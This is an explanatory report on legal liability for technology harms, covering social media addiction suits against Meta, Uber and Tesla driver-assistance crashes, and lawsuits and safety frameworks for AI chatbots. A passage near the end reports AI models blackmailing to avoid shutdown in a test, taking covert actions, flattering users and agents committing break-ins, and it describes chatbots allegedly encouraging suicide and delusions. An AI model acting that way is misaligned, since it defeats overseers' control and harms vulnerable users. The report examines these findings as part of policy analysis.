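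A damages award doesn't require a company to change anything, and $6 million is trivial to Meta. But Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, puts the number of pending cases at about 9,800, some 2,000 of them from school districts. If the other 7,800 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe about $47 billion. Many would lose, and the award may not survive. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), but Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

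New Mexico's case, also from March, was mainly about what Meta had told the public. The state had sued in 2023 after investigators set up a decoy profile of a 13-year-old girl. Its attorney general said the profile was soon flooded with sexual content and solicitations. A Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled people about the risks of sexual exploitation and of harm to young users' mental health, and set civil penalties of $375 million. Neither finding required the jury to decide that Instagram had made any particular child ill.

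In a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided on August 6 that Meta had created a public nuisance, the theory Chicago had tried against the gun industry. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million (S$727 million in the Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay $727m in New Mexico*) on top of the earlier $375 million. Of the new sum, $420 million will pay for treatment. Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*.

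This case best fitted the "bad actors" defence, but Biedscheid gave the defence limited weight. His order restricts what strangers can do. Adults can't message teenagers they aren't connected to, and Meta can't recommend teenagers' accounts to anyone. But he declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms, citing Section 230 and free speech. He also said it would be unfair to require age checks from Meta but not its competitors (CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). Meta said it would appeal.

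In October, another Santa Fe judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy. This third New Mexico ruling was unrelated to child safety and came in a suit that followed the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of users' data (*Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026)). Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026) reports that Meta is confident of winning its appeal.

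### Meta's August settlement

The trial that four states began in Oakland on August 18 was expected to be the most important test. The states accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use, hiding the dangers, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Béjar testified that Meta put profit first, while Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record. Meta settled on August 26, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify.

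Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* adds that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion and that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed and will be paid over ten years, at roughly 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The other $5 billion depends on competitors accepting similar limits and payments.

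| | New Mexico order | August settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time for under-18s on Facebook and Instagram together | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Notifications | Off at night and in school hours | Off at night and in school hours, by default |
| Like counts | Hidden | Hidden |
| Ranking of posts | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised |
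| Duration | 5 years | 10 years for most terms |

The settlement also blocks teenagers from the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent objects. The states might not have won this in court, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that plaintiffs could not call the absence of default time limits and night blocks a product defect. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some critics object to obtaining such terms by settlement, because the terms might not have survived a constitutional challenge if a legislature had imposed them.

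The time limit and the night block are on by default, which experience with software suggests will matter a good deal. Teenagers can also have a feed without personalised ranking, or stop videos from playing automatically, but only if they or a parent ask. Few will ask if they behave like Twitter's users, few of whom turned on two-step login. Meta will also show prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use (Meta, 2026), but similar messages in online casinos persuaded hardly anyone to stop. Infinite scroll stays, as Jennifer King of Stanford University notes in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

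The limit will mostly affect heavy users. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers said they spent 4.8 hours a day on social media, including 1.9 hours on YouTube, 1.5 on TikTok and just under one on Instagram. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument serves Meta's interests, since it wants its rivals under the same rules, but the Instagram users in the 2020 experiment did move to other apps.

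Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too much on parents policing their children. Her criticism is fair for the optional controls, because fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, according to the Washington Post. It is less true of the defaults, which hold if a parent does nothing. An independent auditor will check compliance, and Béjar wants outsiders to measure whether young people come to less harm.

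### Settlements instead of a second verdict

The second Los Angeles trial would have tested the claims of two teenagers, S.J. from Illinois and K.D.B. from Mississippi. They blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for habits that, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), began with YouTube at age 3. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with K.D.B. on October 30, after jury selection had started, and sources told AFP it did so for business reasons (The Straits Times' *Meta settles, leaving Snap sole defendant in new social media trial*). Snap had said the claims misrepresented how the plaintiffs used its app. It settled on November 2, two days before opening statements (The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026)).

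Meta reportedly paid the two teenagers a total of $7 million, but the terms are confidential and no design change has been reported. The settlements kept executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. They are little evidence of whether the feeds harmed the two teenagers.

Schools have had mixed results. A Kentucky district with fewer than 2,000 pupils received $27 million from the four companies before its trial, and YouTube has agreed in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion and add safeguards for teenagers (Claims Journal, *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims*, 2026). But in November a California appeals court refused to revive four districts' negligence and nuisance claims (Curley, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, 2026).

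### When the user kills somebody else

Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022. Survivors and victims' families sued the platforms he had used, arguing that their designs had addicted and radicalised him. On November 23, 2026, New York's highest court rejected the claims by four votes to three. The majority called the gunman's acts "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*. The decision is close to the rule Congress wrote for gun companies in 2005, but the judges reached it by asking what the companies could have foreseen.

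WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that the majority did not decide whether Section 230 protected Meta, Google, Snap and Reddit, though Reuters read the ruling as leaving their immunity in place. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group partly funded by technology companies, said responsibility lay with Gendron. Judge Jenny Rivera, dissenting in part, wanted a jury to decide whether earlier mass shootings had put the companies on notice.

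Judge Caitlin Halligan, who agreed with the result, wrote that users directly harmed by an addictive design might have a claim, unlike the people those users go on to hurt. John Elmore, a lawyer for the families, objected that the gunman could then sue over his own addiction while his victims' relatives could not. That result would be hard to explain to the families, but it reflects how likely each harm is. A company with millions of teenage users can expect some to lose sleep and become depressed, and it can design its product with that in mind, but hardly any of them will commit murder.

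## Driver assistance from 2016: the inattentive driver

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the driver. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, and Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road. A driver who stops watching has neglected his duty, but the car is doing most of the driving. Such a car falls between a tool, which does what its user makes it do, and a system that acts on its own.

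### Who is driving

The car industry sorts automation into six levels, which come from the engineers' association SAE International.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or brakes in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Drive, with some help |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road all the time and correct the car |
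| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in a set area or set conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

Autopilot is a Level 2 system. The levels describe how the car and the person divide the work, and a higher number doesn't mean the car drives well. A Level 4 prototype may need a person watching it as much as a Tesla on Autopilot does.

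The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, warns in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that names such as Autopilot and Nissan's ProPilot can add to public confusion about what these cars can do.

### Why people watch badly

Psychologists were studying how people monitor automatic equipment long before cars could steer themselves. In simulated factories and air traffic control, they found that people check the equipment less than they should, a tendency they call automation complacency. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare, so operators tend to be less watchful when equipment is more reliable.

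Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles, and its driver, who has learned not to trust it, catches 99 percent of them. Over 100,000 miles the car makes 10,000 mistakes and the driver misses 100. Engineers then improve the car so that it makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, or 100 over the same distance. If the driver relaxes and catches only half of them, he misses 50. The car makes one-hundredth as many mistakes, but the number he misses falls only by half. If he stops watching altogether, he misses all 100, as many as before the improvement.

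Much of this research involved trained operators, and private drivers have their own lives at stake, which should help them concentrate. That may not be enough, since seat belts also protected drivers' own lives and most Americans didn't wear them until the law required it. Inattention has a behavioural remedy, which is telling drivers to watch the road, and a design remedy, which is a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and software that slows the car when he looks away for too long.

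### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can protect machines in a similar way. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if he had little control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and cooling water was draining out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. Readers of one report learned only near its end that the plant's design had made it hard to control.

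Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automatic systems. One pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

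Elish acknowledges that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes. As a counterexample, she cites the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The operators could not have known that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

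Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators take more blame than they deserve. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

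| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

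Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing. People had continued to jaywalk after Los Angeles began fining jaywalkers in 1925. Uber knew this, since it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

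Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. During that second the operator got no warning. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but the British laboratory Thatcham Research got similar results in a physical test with a dummy.

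Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the centre console, once for 26 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber had made her job harder. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the rest. Uber therefore had good reason to know that some operators weren't watching the road.

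The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put a second person back in the car, installed a camera system that raised an alert when the driver looked away, left Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay.

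### Who answered for the death

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that she did not explain why, so outsiders can't tell whether she thought the company blameless or the case too hard to prove.

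Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian*. The prosecutor told the court that her only job had been to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said that with one person in the car, a crash had been bound to happen. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, but no trial tested that claim.

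Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the prosecution better than the investigation. The NTSB found failures by the operator, the company, the state and the pedestrian, but only the operator faced a criminal charge. However, the idea applies to people who had little control. The Air France pilots had minutes to make sense of contradictory alarms, whereas Vasquez had an ordinary brake pedal and needed only to look up, so she deserved some of the blame. Uber also faced some consequences. According to Meyer (2019), it settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona.

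### Autopilot and foreseeable misuse

Tesla has always said the driver is responsible. When it released Autopilot's steering feature in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and said this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". In the same remarks, he said the feature was "almost to the point" where they could take their hands off.

Older Teslas checked for the driver's hands by sensing pressure on the steering wheel. According to InsideEVs, a driver could defeat the check by jamming an orange into the wheel. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether the driver was paying attention.

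NHTSA, which can order recalls, reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and found three patterns that covered 467 of them, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left the road because of poor grip.

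Tesla could cite the 211 crashes as proof that drivers were at fault. NHTSA accepted that drivers had misused Autopilot but called the misuse foreseeable, because the system's weak controls and warnings had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of it and what it could do. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a part.

Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023. It conceded in its defect report, which NHTSA quotes, that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that the update had reached 2,002,587 of 2,031,220 cars by July 2025, or 98.6 percent, a rate that few recalls requiring a garage visit match.

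But the number of updated cars doesn't show whether the update worked. In 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because updated cars had crashed and its tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Regulators had made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when they accepted automatic seat belts that the owner could unhook.

These counts cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall, because nobody knows how many of the same trips would have ended in a crash without it. Tesla reports fewer crashes per mile when Autopilot is on, but people use it mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

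### The Miami verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the blame on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). Juries in California had cleared Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023.

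The Miami jury awarded about $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owes a third of the compensation, or $43 million, plus all the punitive damages. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement caps the punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, which would cut what it owes to $172 million (IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot Crash*). The plaintiffs say the cap is three times the whole compensation, or about $387 million, so it wouldn't reduce the award.

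The verdict goes further than *Larsen*, in which the driver blamed the car's design only for making his injuries worse. Here the plaintiffs blamed Tesla for helping to cause the crash by encouraging McGee to rely on the car too much. According to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026), the jury heard Musk's past claims about Autopilot, and Tesla objected to that.

In its motion to overturn the award, Tesla warned that the verdict would "chill innovation" and harm road safety (Fortune (2025)). This argument has some merit, because a carmaker that adds a useful feature takes on the risk that people will misuse it. But a carmaker can reduce that risk by describing the feature accurately and checking that drivers are watching the road. The NTSB had asked for checks on driver attention two years before the crash.

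In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeals court to reject any duty to install features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal was still pending that month.

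### Taxis without a driver

The designers of Google's self-driving car decided that they could not solve the problem of handing control back to a person in an emergency, so they set out instead to build a car that would not need a driver. The project became the company Waymo, which in 2020 opened a taxi service to the public around Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

A passenger in the back of such a taxi may be asleep or drunk without doing anything wrong. If the car runs a red light, its occupants can't be at fault, and the company that built the software and runs the fleet is in effect the driver. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026 California has let the police send a notice to the company instead.

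Companies can still blame other road users. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its test cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind, and the driver behind is normally at fault in a rear-end crash. But Elish suggests that Google's cars, which were in similar crashes, may have driven in ways people didn't expect. She offers no evidence that this caused the crashes.

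Counting every crash, whoever caused it, avoids the argument about fault. Waymo's researchers did this in 2025 and reported that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company was assessing its own product, and serious crashes are so rare that the margin of error is wide. But American companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the count.

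In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM, and fled. The taxi braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. The other driver was plainly to blame for the first impact, but only Cruise was responsible for the dragging. California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials believed it had withheld video of the dragging. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

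## AI developers from 2022: how far they stress misuse

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and Anthropic offered rivals within months. In their safety documents, these companies partly follow the older industries' focus on misuse. Their firmest rules concern misuse, but they also test for dangers that come from the models themselves.

### What the safety frameworks track

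A safety framework is a developer's public account of the dangers it tests new models for and the protections it will add if a model becomes too capable. The table sorts the dangers by who would cause the harm.

| Framework | Misuse by people | The system's own conduct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | None | AI that speeds up AI research |
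| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Reasoning that lets a model undermine human control | AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones | None | Sabotage by a system people rely on; automated research |

Faster AI research counts as both a misuse risk and a risk from the models themselves, because thieves or governments could exploit the results and models could improve faster than people can check them. Anthropic's sabotage category covers systems that act on their own and systems that a person directs.

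Seven of the twelve dangers are purely misuse, but sorting them takes judgement, as Heinrich's sorting did. A test of whether a model can break into computers gives the same result no matter who wants the break-in. After the agent incidents of 2026, cyberattacks could reasonably move to the last column, which would leave five that are purely misuse.

The companies also treat misuse differently from dangers that come from the model's own conduct. OpenAI has a second list of five dangers that it studies without firm thresholds, and four of them concern the model's own conduct, such as hiding its abilities during a test or copying itself to other computers. Google DeepMind described its approach to models that undermine control as exploratory. The companies do emphasize misuse, partly because it is easier to test whether a model can explain a weapon than whether it would deceive its makers.

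All three frameworks concentrate on disasters. None tracks the danger that a lonely or suicidal person will come to harm by talking to a chatbot, the subject of most of the lawsuits.

### Rules for users and reports on abusers

Developers deal with that danger partly through usage policies, which list what customers may not do. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer connected with the Partnership on AI, compares the companies' rules on self-harm as of February 2026. Meta bans people from using its Llama models for self-harm and gives software developers a filter that can block replies involving it. Google's rule for its Gemini app restricts what the chatbot produces. If a message looks likely to involve suicide, Gemini is supposed to show crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. The Chinese company DeepSeek's terms did not mention self-harm.

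A ban on self-harm is a behavioural remedy that depends on a desperate person obeying the terms of use, whereas a rule about the chatbot's replies is a design remedy that can protect someone who has never read them. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how their models should behave.

Threat reports are about misuse by definition. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024, including scammers and covert propagandists. Such reports include only the abusers a company caught. They are also poor evidence of a company's priorities, because companies report their models' own failures elsewhere.

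### A study of the companies' language

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publicly write about safety. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and collected the top 25 results. After removing irrelevant pages, they had 75 documents, gathered by July 2025. Of these, 38 were updates on topics such as new policies, 28 were opinion pieces and 9 were guidance or research.

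The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that looks at who holds power in a text and what the text leaves out. Two of them coded a sample separately and settled their differences, and one then coded the whole set. They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across developers, users and governments, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. Google, for example, warned that users might trust AI too much and advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible.

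The claim that developers blame users is broader than this evidence supports. A Google policy paper puts companies "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", which accepts a duty but describes the danger as coming from other people. The paper also describes an unintended failure, in which a robot barista throws the coffee to deliver it faster. Google first published the paper in 2019, so it is weak evidence of how the company talks about chatbots.

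De and colleagues did not count how often the companies mentioned misuse or misalignment, and they say their readings cannot be generalised. Their best-supported finding is the gap between the companies' promises of care and their acceptance of consequences. Relatedly, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) point out in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* that "responsible AI" has no agreed definition that outsiders could hold a company to.

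Developers have also published a good deal of evidence that their own models misbehave. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office where an executive planned to shut them down, and its own Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The scenario left the models few other options, so the figure does not predict ordinary behaviour. That September OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, reported that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 percent of their tests, and in 0.4 percent after special training. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Meta's research on teenagers, by contrast, reached the public through leaks and lawsuits. A company may gain from warning that its product is powerful, but the behaviour described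 in these findings is hard to blame on users.

### Adam Raine and the terms of use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say that he started using ChatGPT for homework and gradually confided in it. They allege that by January 2025 it was discussing suicide methods with him. By their count, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

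The family says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be warm, agreeable and always available so that people would come to depend on it, and rushed the GPT-4o model to market. Fortune (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. The family also points out that ChatGPT can refuse outright when someone asks for copyrighted text.

In its court answer of November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy and said that ChatGPT had not caused it. Carrier Management (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he wrote that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him.

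OpenAI then argued that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", the cause included his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Futurism's *Terms of Service*). It said that he had deliberately worked around the safety filters by disguising his intentions (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). PC Gamer reports that OpenAI relied on its ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also cited a term under which users agree not to treat the chatbot's answers as their only source of truth.

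The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The same day, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to make its case respectfully. It said the family had quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

Some of this is routine, since a defendant's lawyers list every available defence to avoid losing one. But "unforeseeable" is hard to defend, because OpenAI's own policy had banned this use. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. It is clearly foreseeable that a suicidal teenager would ask a chatbot about suicide, and "misuse" may not be the right word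 for it.

Causation is OpenAI's better argument. A boy who had been suicidal for years might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT, and its more than 100 referrals to help are evidence in OpenAI's favor. They don't settle the question, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. A jury would need the whole transcript to judge which messages mattered.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports an October 2026 test that offers some evidence on design, because it kept the user's conduct roughly the same. Researchers had a language model play people in crisis, including a teenage girl, and talk to several chatbots. Anthropic's Claude gave seriously harmful replies in 8 to 12 percent of tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 10 to 23 percent. In one example, both asked directly about suicidal intent in their first response,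 while Google's Gemini later described a suicidal wish as a "desire for peace". The ranges for Claude and GPT-5.5 overlap, and no real person was at risk. Still, if the users are the same, they can't explain differences between products.

No jury has decided the Raine case. In February 2026 a court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. One San Francisco judge now handles the preliminary stages of all twelve. In October lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group.

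In one of the coordinated cases, the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his belief that she was spying on him. His own estate has also sued. In April 2026 a federal judge let that case continue alongside the one for his mother, because whether ChatGPT encouraged self-harm is a different question from whether it encouraged harm to others (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Judge Halligan drew a similar distinction in the Buffalo case, where it weakened the bystanders' claims. The claim over Adams's death may do better if the plaintiffs can show that the chatbot discussed her by name.

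### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), report that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. Florida was the first state to sue, in June, alleging defective design, negligence and deceptive practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026).

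The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They say that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and flattered users to keep them engaged. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The suits cite agents that commit computer crimes against the user's wishes, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tested such agents.

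The states want penalties, damages and changes to the way ChatGPT treats young people. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. A state court hearing a consumer case is poorly equipped to judge whether OpenAI can ensure this. The deception claims are more promising because, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, a state can win by showing that the company misled people, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

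Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. The states' method comes from earlier cases. Kentucky's suit against the companion app Character.AI relies on a law firm that helped lead the opioid and social media litigation (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*).

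OpenAI did not blame users in its public reply. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

### The older industries' defences

| | Guns | Software | Social media | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
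| Terms of use | Rarely matter | Licences limit what buyers can claim | Ban children under 13 | Ban self-harm and limit what users can claim |
| Policing users | Left to dealers and police | Left to customers | Mass removal of accounts | Bans on accounts, with public reports |
| Defaults | Fixed at sale | The maker can change them by update | The company sets them | The company sets them, unless it publishes the model |
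| Legal shield | PLCAA, since 2005 | None, but courts enforce licences | Section 230, which courts have narrowed | None, but politicians have proposed some |

OpenAI's terms resemble the Windows XP licence. They cap damages at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. The cap may hold up if a business sues over an error in a report, but it is much weaker in a case like the Raines', because American courts rarely let a manufacturer use a contract to escape liability for a death, and minors can cancel most contracts.

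Banning accounts works better against a network of scammers than against one dangerous person. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over violent messages. It did not tell the police because it judged that the messages did not meet its standard for doing so. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Nobody can know whether contacting the police would have prevented the killings.

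OpenAI changed its defaults after the Raines sued. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, including alerts when a teenager seems to be in distress. A parent has to link the accounts first, and few parents did the equivalent on Instagram. In 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applying stricter settings to those who seem to be under 18. This protects teenagers whose parents do nothing, though it will also restrict some adults.

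Gun makers asked Congress for protection from the cities' lawsuits and got it, but AI developers have no such law. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in June 2025, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system to serve a client and something goes wrong. The developer would have to publish the model's specifications and known limits, and would not be protected for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

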